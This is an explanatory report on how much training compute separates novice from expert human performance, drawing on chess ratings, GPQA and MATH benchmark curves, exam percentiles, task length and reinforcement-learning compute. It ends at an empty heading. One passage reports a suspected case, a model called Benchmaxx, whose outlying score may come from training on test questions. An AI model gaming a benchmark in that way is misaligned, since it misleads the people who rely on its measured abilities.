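Ruoss and colleagues rated only their largest network on games against people alone. On the website Lichess it reached a rating of 2,895, which they describe as grandmaster level, but its rating against bots was 2,299. They suggest that people resign lost positions that a bot would play on, that bots punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the ratings aren't comparable because people and bots rarely play each other.

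The 2,895 is also a blitz rating, from games in which each player has only a few minutes. Extra time helps people but not the network, which takes about 0.06 seconds per move. The network would therefore probably rank lower among humans in slow tournament games, and matching the champion there would take more training compute.

The evidence for later networks is weaker. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, won 5–0 without search against a player rated above 2,100. A player rated only 200 points above that opponent would win five games in a row about a quarter of the time, so the match alone doesn't establish grandmaster strength.

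Search changes the results more than anything else. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, 400 simulations per move raised AlphaZero from 1,777 to 2,470 Elo and an earlier Leela network from 2,292 to 2,858, with no extra training. At 185 Elo per order of magnitude of training compute, gains of that size would take 3 to 4 more orders of magnitude. A chess width measured without search therefore can't be compared with a Go width measured with it.

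## How wide language-model benchmark curves are

Researchers usually measure language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and report the percentage that a model answers correctly. A plot of that percentage against training compute shows how many OOMs separate a model that guesses from one that gets nearly everything right. On two widely used tests of science and mathematics, that gap is roughly 5 to 7 OOMs. The human range can be narrower, because novices may score well above the guessing level and experts well below a perfect score.

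### The logistic curve

A percentage score has a floor and a ceiling. A model that finds every question too hard still gets about 25% on a test with four choices per question, or close to 0% if it has to write out the answer. A model that finds every question easy can't score above 100%, or above a somewhat lower limit if the answer key contains mistakes. The score climbs in between, so the plot looks like a stretched letter S. The usual equation for it is a logistic curve with a guessing floor:

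score = g + (c − g) / (1 + e^(−k × (x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, g is the floor, c is the ceiling, m is the value of x at which the score is halfway between g and c, and k is the steepness.

The transition width is the number of OOMs over which the score goes from 10% to 90% of the way from floor to ceiling. At the 10% point the exponential term equals 9, and at the 90% point it equals 1/9. These points lie ln(9)/k below and above m, which gives

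Transition width = 2 × ln(9) / k ≈ 4.4 / k

Slope at the midpoint = (c − g) × k / 4

A four-choice test with k = 1 has a transition width of 4.4 OOMs and gains about 19 percentage points per OOM at its midpoint. Combining the two formulas turns a slope into a width:

Transition width ≈ 1.1 × (c − g) / slope at the midpoint

The 10% and 90% marks are a convention. Going from 1% to 99% of the way takes 9.2/k OOMs, more than twice as many as going from 10% to 90%, because progress is slow near both ends. Close to the ceiling, each further OOM divides the remaining error by about the same factor, as in scaling laws for loss.

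### Why a test can be wide when each question is narrow

Item response theory, a statistical framework for analyzing exams, helps to explain what sets the steepness. It gives every question its own curve. With compute standing in for the test-taker's ability, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (x − d)))

where d is the question's difficulty, meaning the log compute at which a model has an even chance, and a is how quickly the question flips from wrong to right. The score on the whole test is the average of these curves.

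Suppose each question flips within half an OOM, but the easiest tenth of the questions flip at 10²² FLOP or below and the hardest tenth at 10²⁷ or above. If the difficulties follow a bell curve, the widths combine roughly like the sides of a right triangle:

(test width)² ≈ (question width)² + (spread of difficulty)²

The test width is then √(0.5² + 5²), or about 5 OOMs. If each question took 1.5 OOMs to flip instead of 0.5, the test width would be 5.2. If all the questions were equally difficult, it would be 0.5.

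The width of a benchmark curve depends mostly on which questions the designers chose. Adding very easy and very hard questions would widen the curve, so a wide curve is weak evidence that models learn any particular skill slowly.

### Epoch AI's slopes

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, plotted scores on two tests against estimated training compute. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. MATH Level 5 consists of the hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics, and the model has to write its own answer.

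On GPQA Diamond, most models below 10²⁴ FLOP did about as well as chance, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points per OOM. On MATH Level 5 it rose by about 17 points per OOM, with much more scatter. The table shows what these slopes imply for a straight line and for a logistic curve with the same slope at its midpoint.

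| Test | Floor | Points per OOM | OOMs from floor to 90%, straight line | Transition width, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 25% | 12 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0% | 17 | 5.3 | 6.5 |

The straight-line estimate is probably too optimistic near the top, where gains should slow. The logistic figures are probably too high, because Epoch's slopes are averages over many models and a logistic curve is steeper at its midpoint than on average.

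The straight line starts at about 25% at 10²⁴ FLOP and would reach 90% on GPQA Diamond at about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is about 7,000 times the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, the largest estimate in Epoch's data for models released up to October 2024. The line would have been a poor forecast. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 70% in September 2024, which on the line would take 150 times the compute of Llama 3.1-405B. OpenAI did not disclose the model's compute, but a training run that large is very unlikely. The model produces long chains of reasoning before it answers, and the line does not account for this test-time compute.

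### Earlier fits

Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, made one of the first attempts to extend such curves, using the eight model sizes from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. OpenAI trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, far too many for the small ones, so Finnveden plotted scores against the models' loss and used a scaling law to convert loss into compute. To make the tests comparable, Finnveden rescaled each score so that guessing counted as 0 and the best possible result as 1.

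Scores in most of the 11 test categories improved at similar rates. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and logistic curves to them, because one can rarely tell from noisy data where a curve will bend until many points lie beyond the bend. Finnveden thought the lines would probably reach 90% too early and the logistic curves somewhat too late. Either way, another hundredfold increase in compute seemed unlikely to be enough to beat many of the tests.

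Arithmetic and unscrambling words were exceptions, with scores that stayed flat and then rose very fast. Finnveden attributed this to the tasks being narrow, with a trick that a model either has or lacks. In item response theory terms, their questions are all about equally difficult, so the transition is narrow.

Finnveden later added Google's PaLM and PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 to the graphs. GPT-4's average was right on the trend, though only four of the tests had published GPT-4 scores.

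According to Ho, Denain and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), David Owen's 2024 paper *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* found that scores follow a roughly S-shaped curve and are moderately predictable from compute. Forecasts are hardest before a test reaches the steep part of its curve.

### The Rosetta Stone scale

A single test covers only a limited span of ability. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much more capable. Ho and colleagues dealt with this in December 2025 by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

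score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's steepness, which reflects how much its questions vary in difficulty. The formula resembles the one for a single question in item response theory, but applies to a whole test.

They then searched for the values of C, D and α that best matched 1,324 published scores. Models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests, much as chess players who never met can have comparable ratings. The scores determine only relative values, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

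The scale reduces each model to one number, which can mispredict its scores on particular tests. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better than predicted on a coding test and worse on an image-based geography test. The scale's difficulty estimates for the newest tests are probably too high, because few models have yet scored above the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with flat ends in place of the logistic curve. It fitted about equally well, but in the GPQA example the middle 80% of the range spans 5 OOMs on the straight line and 6.9 on the logistic curve.

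Epoch AI maintains the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The index rescales scores so that guessing counts as 0, and adjusts the maximum score for known errors. In the first version of FrontierMath, for example, 43% of the problems in the first three tiers had errors, so the highest possible score was about 57%. A model with a raw score of 50% had therefore covered 88% of the range. Without this adjustment, it would seem to be only halfway up the curve.

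### What a pre-training budget buys

Most of these curves describe typical models. A developer planning a training run wants to know what a good model can achieve after post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from about 7,000 models, most of them modified versions of a few dozen openly available ones. At each level of pre-training compute, it finds the score that only 2% of the models exceeded, and it fits a logistic curve with a floor to those scores.

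At 10²⁴ FLOP, they put the attainable score at 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA. Epoch's trend for GPQA Diamond is near 25% at that compute. At 12 points per OOM, the gap of about 17 points between the typical model and the attainable score equals about 1.4 OOMs of compute, although the two groups ran their tests differently. If the attainable curve is as steep as the typical one, it has the same width but starts at less compute.

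Zhang and colleagues checked the curves by fitting them to one period's models and testing them on the next period's. The share of new models below the curve was off by 2.2 percentage points on average. A flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points, so knowing the compute helped only modestly.

The curves were generally stable over time, with mathematics the main exception. Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, compared with 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Better training methods moved the mathematics curve so much that a width measured in one year may not apply in the next.

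Their fit of scores to model size gives a rough width for each test in the latest period. Assuming the logarithm in their equation is natural, the transition covers about 2.5 OOMs of parameters on MATH Level 5 and 4 on MMLU-Pro. If training data grew in proportion to model size, these widths would be 5 and 8 OOMs of compute. The transition may be wider on knowledge tests because small models can store few facts.

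Pre-training also no longer accounts for all training compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning should receive a larger share of compute as the total grows, and a curve plotted against pre-training compute alone omits that share.

### All-or-nothing scoring and sudden gains

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. If such jumps were real, the transition width for those tasks would be very small.

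Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a score that counts only exactly correct answers can jump while the underlying probabilities change smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a model's hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of its scale, but the test reports only whether that score is above a threshold, so the result jumps from 0 to 1.

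The effect on the width is smaller than this example suggests when the answer is a string of tokens. Suppose a task requires ten tokens in a row, and the chance of getting each one right follows a logistic curve with k = 1. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is the tenth power of the chance for one token. Accuracy per token then takes 4.4 OOMs to go from 10% to 90%, and accuracy on the full answer takes 3.2. Even for extremely long answers, the transition narrows by only about 30%. The full-answer curve looks sudden mainly because it has a long flat start. Its midpoint comes 2.6 OOMs later than the per-token midpoint, where a model gets half of the tokens right but only about one full answer in a thousand.

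Several researchers have disputed that scoring alone explains sudden improvements on benchmarks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice tests with smooth measures, such as the probability the model gave to the correct option. Performance still started to improve only once the model's loss fell below a certain level.

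The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, show jumps under other metrics too. It also criticizes how Schaeffer and colleagues detected jumps. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below their cutoff for emergence, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on addition from different random starting points fell into separate clusters of good and bad performance, even on a continuous measure of error. A researcher who trains one model per size could therefore see a jump where the average over many runs would rise gradually.

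The dispute matters more for forecasts of when a curve will start to rise than for the human range. If people and models take the same test under the same rules, stricter scoring lowers both their scores. It changes the compute at which a model matches a given person only if it changes which of them does better.

### Models from different years

Algorithms improve while compute grows, so in a plot that combines models from several years, some of the gains from better methods look like gains from compute. In 2024, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B five months after Meta released Llama 3-70B, using almost the same estimated compute (7.8 and 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, respectively). In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5-72B scored 58% on MATH Level 5 and Llama 3-70B scored 22%. At 17 points per OOM, that gap is equivalent to about 2 OOMs of compute.

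Comparing models from the same family, which share most of their training methods, removes much of this effect. Epoch's data allow three such comparisons.

| Models | OOMs apart | GPQA Diamond, points per OOM | MATH Level 5, points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 to 27 billion parameters | 0.7 | 4 | 7 |
| Llama 3, 8 to 70 billion | 1.0 | 8 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 0.7 | 9 | 9 |
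| Epoch's trend across all models | | 12 | 17 |

Every slope within a family is shallower than the overall trend. At 8 points per OOM, going from guessing to 90% on GPQA Diamond takes about 8 OOMs instead of 5.4. The individual slopes are rough, since each comes from two models and the GPQA scores have standard errors of about 2 to 4 points.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) explains that each model family and each benchmark has its own scaling coefficients, so researchers often fit a curve to only three to five models. The paper addresses this by treating families as differing only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. On a plot, their curves would have the same shape but different starting points, and a trend through all of them would cross from older curves to newer ones.

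The Rosetta Stone scale gives another estimate of this error. Ho and colleagues measured how much capability rises with compute within three families of Llama models and across all models with known compute. They also ran a regression that accounts for release date. The table converts their results to capability units per OOM, and then to the transition width of a benchmark that spans 2 units, which is about twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

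| Estimate | Units per OOM | Transition width in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Within Llama families | 0.39 | 5.2 |
| All models combined | 0.51 | 3.9 |
| All models, accounting for release date | about 0.28 | about 7 |

Combining all models gives a width about a quarter narrower than the estimate within families. That within-family estimate is uncertain, because the three Llama generations gave slopes from 0.28 to 0.46 units per OOM. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 had the shallowest slope. Release date and compute also rise together, so a regression can't separate their effects cleanly.

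### Missing and uncertain compute figures

Many leading developers don't publish how much compute they use. Among the models in Epoch AI's data released up to October 2024, seven versions scored 50% or more on GPQA Diamond, and only one of them, Llama 3.1-405B, had a compute estimate. The top of the curve is therefore based on very few points. If the missing models used more compute than the others and scored above the trend, the measured slope is too shallow and the width too large. If they scored well because of better methods at ordinary levels of compute, leaving them out changes the slope little.

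Even the available figures are often rough. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of five. Its estimate for GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could be ten times too high or too low, and its estimate for Mistral Large is based on a press report of how much the company spent.

Random errors like these flatten a fitted slope because they spread the points horizontally. If true log compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 OOMs across the models and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 OOMs, the fitted slope is 80% of the true slope, since 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.25²) = 0.8. The estimated width is then 25% too large, which partly offsets the error from combining models of different years.

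### Test questions seen in training

A model may have seen the test questions, or close copies, during training. Zhang and colleagues describe a suspicious case, a model called Benchmaxx with about one billion parameters. It scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%. At Epoch's slope, a 40-point gain would normally take more than 2 OOMs of compute. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but they used the 98th percentile instead of the highest score because of such outliers.

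Leaked questions can distort the width in either direction. If mostly the newer and larger models were trained on them, scores rise too steeply with compute and the test looks narrow. If models of every size were trained on them, the curve flattens and the test looks wide. On an older version of the public leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues used, extra compute eventually brought little or no gain on five of the six tests. They attribute this to the tests being too old or badly contaminated.

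Tests for a general effect have found little. Zhang and colleagues found that models released after the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, did slightly better on it than their scores on older problems predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ho and colleagues found models 0.12 capability units stronger on benchmarks where leading developers publish their scores than on benchmarks where they don't, also not a significant difference. At 0.39 units per OOM, that would correspond to about 0.3 OOMs of compute.

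## Placing human novices and experts on language-model curves

Placing people's scores on a curve of model scores against training compute shows which part of the curve covers the human range. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, non-experts and experts are about 2.6 OOMs of training compute apart on the full question set and about 3.8 OOMs apart on its Diamond subset. With a method based on exam results, the gap between the median professional and the best of 2 million is about 4 OOMs.

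The calculation takes four steps.

1. Choose a novice group and an expert group, and give both the questions that the models answer.
2. Fit a curve to the models' scores against the logarithm of training compute.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches each group's average score.
4. Divide the expert compute by the novice compute and take the base-10 logarithm.

### GPQA with all its questions

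*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test, found that experts in a question's field answered 65% correctly and skilled people from other fields answered 34%. The expert score rises to 74% excluding clear mistakes that the experts recognized afterwards.

Epoch AI's trend line starts at about 25% at 10²⁴ FLOP and rises by 12 points per OOM, so the compute that matches a given score is

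log₁₀(compute) = 24 + (score − 25) / 12

Non-experts: 24 + (34 − 25) / 12 = 24.75, or 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Experts: 24 + (65 − 25) / 12 = 27.33, or 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Width: 27.33 − 24.75 ≈ 2.6 OOMs

By this estimate, a model needs about 380 times as much training compute to match an expert as to match a non-expert. With the adjusted expert score of 74%, the gap is 3.3 orders of magnitude, or about 2,000 times.

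The choice of curve matters about as much. A logistic curve with the same slope at its midpoint gives 3.3 OOMs for the unadjusted scores, and a slope of 8 points per OOM, as seen within some model families, gives 3.9. Epoch fitted its line to Diamond scores, so all these figures also depend on the assumption that models improve at the same rate on the full set.

The gap between a beginner and the best scientist is probably larger than 2.6 OOMs, because neither group was at an end of the human range. The non-experts were specialists in other fields who had internet access and often spent more than half an hour on a question, so a beginner would do worse. The experts were ordinary specialists, and the best people in their fields would presumably do better.

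### The Diamond subset

GPQA Diamond contains 198 of the questions. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* says that domain experts agreed on the answers to these questions, while experts from other fields failed to find them. It reports that graduate-level experts score 60% to 80% on Diamond.

OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its o1 model. They scored just under 70% on GPQA, according to Human Progress' *In Awe Scientists Impressed by Latest ChatGPT Model o1*, which reprints part of a *Nature* article. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page credits an expert score of 69.7% to the original study, but that number is so close to OpenAI's that it may be the same measurement.

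The novice score is harder to establish. Diamond contains these questions because non-experts got them wrong, so the original non-experts' score on it is artificially low. Guessing gives 25%. A newer group, tested in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), did better, choosing the correct option in 38.2% of 513 responses. But the test interface always listed the correct answer first. On the study's other tests, participants picked the first option only 20.9% of the time, so they may have known some of the Diamond answers or noticed the pattern.

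| Questions and groups | Novice score | Expert score | Width in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 34% | 65% | 2.6 |
| Full set, ignoring experts' clear mistakes | 34% | 74% | 3.3 |
| Diamond, novices guess | 25% | 70% | 3.8 |
| Diamond, novices guess, Anthropic's expert range | 25% | 60–80% | 2.9–4.6 |
| Diamond, 2026 participants as novices | 38% | 70% | 2.7 |

If the novices guess, switching from the full set to Diamond multiplies the ratio of expert to novice compute by about 15 (1.2 OOMs). The trend line is the same in both cases, so the increase comes from changes in the people and the questions, and the questions changed in a way that favored a large gap.

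A novice who guesses also has no definite place on the compute curve, because every model below about 10²⁴ FLOP scores about the same as guessing. The 3.8 OOMs therefore start only where models begin to beat guessing, so Diamond can't show how much compute separates a complete beginner from a scientist in another field.

### Exam percentiles and standard deviations

Large public exams avoid the problem of small groups because thousands of people take them and their score distributions are published. Greenblatt of Redwood Research used these exams to estimate how many standard deviations (SDs) of human skill a model gains per order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute.

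The method assumes a bell curve, converts each model's percentile into standard deviations (SD) above or below the average, and takes the difference between two models. For example, OpenAI placed o1-preview at the 62nd percentile of competitors on the programming site Codeforces and the later o1 at the 89th. These are 0.3 and 1.2 SD above the average, so the gain was 0.9 SD.

Greenblatt compared GPT-3.5 with the version of GPT-4 that could not read images. GPT-3.5 took around 10 times less compute to train, and Greenblatt thinks it was also somewhat too small for its training length. That puts the gap at 1 to 1.5 OOMs of effective compute.

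| Exam | GPT-4's lead in SDs | SD per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, reading and math | 0.5 | 0.3–0.5 |
| GRE, quantitative | 1.0 | 0.7–1.0 |
| LSAT | 1.2 | 0.8–1.2 |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 | 0.9–1.4 |
| AP calculus | 1.9 | 1.3–1.9 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.8–1.2 |

The average is about 1 SD per OOM. Greenblatt's working figure is slightly higher, at 1.2, partly because a comparison of brain size with IQ gives 2 to 6 SD per OOM. The best of 2 million people is about 5 SD above the median, so the width from median to best is

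5 / 1.2 ≈ 4.2 OOMs

This figure assumes that some of the extra compute goes into running more and faster copies of the AI, so the range would probably be narrower for a developer who used all of it to improve the AI's quality.

The rate varies widely by exam. A gain of 5 SD could take as little as 2.6 OOMs at the AP calculus rate or as much as 15 at the SAT rate. The SAT and the GRE also leave little room for stronger models to score higher. GPT-4 with image input, for example, scored 169 out of 170 on the verbal GRE.

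The same two models improved much less on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-3.5 scored 28.1% and GPT-4 scored 35.7%. That gain covers about a sixth of the distance from guessing to the experts' 70%. By the exam method, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 covers about a quarter of the distance from the median professional to the best of 2 million. Both models scored close to the guessing level, where scores respond little to compute, so the low gain is not strong evidence against the exam method. The gain may also be low because GPQA came out in November 2023, after OpenAI had released both models, while versions of the exams had circulated for years.

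### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Davidson reached a similar figure by judgment. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimated that GPT-3 took 100 times as many FLOP to train as GPT-2 and that its algorithms were about 3 times as efficient, for a total of 2.5 OOMs of effective compute. Davidson then guessed that two more jumps of that size, or 5 OOMs, would take an AI from being able to do 20% of language-based tasks to being able to do all of them.

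Davidson lowered this to about 4 OOMs because a scaling law published in 2022 showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little data. With a better balance between model size and data, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have taken less compute.

Davidson warned that comparing the gap between two GPT models with the gap between weak and strong humans is "fraught", partly because people may not notice differences between systems much less intelligent than themselves. If GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 by more than people noticed, fewer than two such jumps might cover the human gap, and the estimate of 4 OOMs would be too high.

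The estimate also covers a different span from the one in GPQA. Going from a fifth of language tasks to all of them includes differences in difficulty between tasks, while the width for one skill does not. Davidson also looked at other scaling studies, in which 2 OOMs of compute raised scores on large collections of tests by roughly 10% to 40%. If those are percentage points, each OOM adds 5 to 20 points, and closing the 31-point gap between non-experts and experts on the full GPQA set would take 1.5 to 6 OOMs.

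### Task length

Models can also be compared with people by how long tasks take people to complete. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, times people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plotted these lengths against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ten times more compute corresponded to tasks about 5 times longer (10^0.694) across all the models, and 3.2 times longer (10^0.509) across four GPT models alone.

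We can turn these slopes into a width by choosing two task lengths. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so one-month tasks are 2.2 orders of magnitude longer than one-hour tasks.

All models: 2.2 / 0.694 ≈ 3.2 OOMs

GPT models only: 2.2 / 0.509 ≈ 4.4 OOMs

A commenter on the post pointed out that the choice of unit matters. A calendar month has about 730 hours, and using it instead of a working month would add another 0.9 OOMs at the first slope.

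The post could not separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B took about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could handle much longer tasks, so some of the fivefold gain comes from newer methods. If the methods were held fixed, the width would be larger. Compute accounted for 73% of the variation in task length, and release date tracked it even more closely.

Task length also doesn't directly measure how novices and experts differ, because it is based on one group's working times. If beginners took five times as long as the people METR timed, using beginners' times would make every model's task length five times longer but leave the slope unchanged. To place both groups on the curve, researchers would need to test which tasks beginners can finish at all.

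### Who takes the test and how hard they try

At 12 points per OOM, a one-point error in a human score changes the width by 0.08 OOMs. On a 198-question test, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, or 0.3 OOMs, from chance alone. The true error is larger because the score also depends on which experts took part.

Unmotivated participants make the range look narrower. If people in both groups click at random on a fifth of the questions, the gap between the groups' scores shrinks by a fifth, and so does the measured width of the range. A measured width of 2.6 OOMs would then correspond to a true width of 3.2.

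Few published comparisons provide enough detail to judge this. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, developers should report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use, along with any important differences between the human and AI tests. OpenAI's announcement gives the experts' qualifications but not their number or how long they had.

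*TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing AI experiments, used a more careful human baseline. Its 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They were paid to read for 4 to 16 hours before they started. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the models.

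The expert baseline on each task is the best human attempt, which is a higher bar than a typical expert's attempt. If experts' results follow a bell curve, the better of two attempts is on average 0.56 SD above a typical one, or about 0.5 OOMs at Greenblatt's rate. *TasteVal* has no human novices. Its "naive baseline" is a deliberately weak submission that the researchers wrote themselves, so the test can't be used to measure the gap between novices and experts.

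For the lower end, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. On GPQA, such a group would probably score close to chance. The proposal would work better on tests of everyday skills, where ordinary adults score well above chance.

### Time limits and ceilings

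People and models rarely work under equal limits. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, an OpenAI model based on o1 worked under the human rules, with ten hours for six problems and at most 50 submissions for each. It scored 213 points and placed at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the same model scored 362, enough for a gold medal. Gold medals go to roughly the top twelfth of contestants, so the looser limit raised the model's standing by about 1.4 SD, or 1.2 OOMs at Greenblatt's rate.

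Taking the most common of several answers helps less on GPQA. With 32 answers, Anthropic raised Claude 3 Opus's score on GPQA Diamond from 53.3% to 59.5%, a gain equivalent to about 0.5 orders of magnitude of training compute on Epoch's line.

Small errors in the expert score matter much more near the top of a test. On the logistic curve used above, raising the expert score from 60% to 65% adds 0.4 OOMs to the width, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 1.2. A test on which experts get nearly everything right therefore gives a poor estimate of the upper end and can't separate a good expert from the best one.

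GPQA Diamond has the opposite problem, because its experts score around 70% and current models score far higher. By September 2026, the three best models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard scored between 94.7% and 95.5%, less than two questions apart, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the test "clearly saturated". Older models' scores can still show where experts fall on the curve, but newer models can't improve the fit there.

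### Memorized questions and missing skills

Anthropic tested Claude 3 on official LSAT practice tests from 2019 and 2020 and on an official GRE practice test. These tests predate the model, so its training data may have included the questions or discussions of them. A model that has memorized an answer can get the question right without the skill a person needs to answer it.

OpenAI cautioned that o1's score on GPQA Diamond does not make it more capable than a PhD in every respect, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Its score also varied widely by subject, from 93% in physics to 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry. At 12 points per OOM, the gap between physics and chemistry is equivalent to 2.3 OOMs, almost as large as the estimated width of the human range on the full set. The compute at which a model matches an expert could therefore differ greatly between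 sciences, although some of the gap may exist because the chemistry questions are harder for people too.

Models that outscore experts on written questions can still do worse than people on other kinds of tasks. Epoch AI staff laid out the labeled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. In May 2026, long after leading models had passed the experts on GPQA, the best model scored around 40%. Epoch's informal trials suggest that people can finish the task in well under half an hour.

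## The human range measured in reinforcement-learning compute

The GPQA and MATH curves count mainly pre-training compute. Since late 2024, much of the progress on hard mathematics and programming problems has come from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful attempts more likely. On the programming site Codeforces, going from about the median competitor to the best takes roughly 3 to 4 OOMs of reinforcement-learning compute. Other readings of the evidence range from about 1 to 7 OOMs, partly because the models' reasoning also got longer and their training problems got better.

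### How developers train reasoning models

Most leading developers disclose little about this stage. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the main exception. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a model called R1-Zero, starting from a pre-trained model and using no human-written examples of reasoning. Each training step had four parts.

1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, reasoning at length before it answered.
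2. A program checked the answers. For mathematics, it compared the final result with the known one. For code, it ran test cases.
3. The program compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question: advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. The training algorithm adjusted the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

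Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one has −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and they need harder ones as the model improves.

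DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. As training went on, the answers became longer and the model checked its own work more often, although DeepSeek rewarded only correctness and format.

### Why researchers count this compute separately

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of the compute for pre-training, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. When the share is that small, a developer can raise reinforcement-learning compute tenfold without adding much to the total. If s is the ratio of reinforcement-learning compute to pre-training compute before the increase, then

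Rise in total compute = (1 + 10s) / (1 + s)

| Ratio before the increase | Rise in total compute | Rise in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09-fold | 0.04 |
| 3.75% | 1.3-fold | 0.12 |
| 20% | 2.5-fold | 0.40 |
| 100% | 5.5-fold | 0.74 |

The human range can therefore look wide or narrow depending on which compute is measured. If a model's reinforcement-learning compute grows 10,000-fold as it passes through the human range and ends at 10% of its pre-training compute, the range spans 4 orders of magnitude of reinforcement-learning compute but only 0.04 orders of magnitude of total compute.

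The ratio of reinforcement-learning compute to pre-training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) put reinforcement learning for R1, the model DeepSeek developed after R1-Zero, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (20% of pre-training compute) and 2 trillion generated tokens. A lower figure is more likely given DeepSeek's settings, at least for R1-Zero. DeepSeek capped that model's answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that, so reinforcement learning could have generated at most 0.2 trillion tokens.

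Counting reinforcement-learning compute separately also creates a problem at the novice end. Before any reinforcement learning, a pre-trained model can already outperform a beginner. Its reinforcement-learning compute is then zero, which has no logarithm, so the width of the human range in orders of magnitude can be measured only from a skill level above the pre-trained model's.

### From o1-preview to o3

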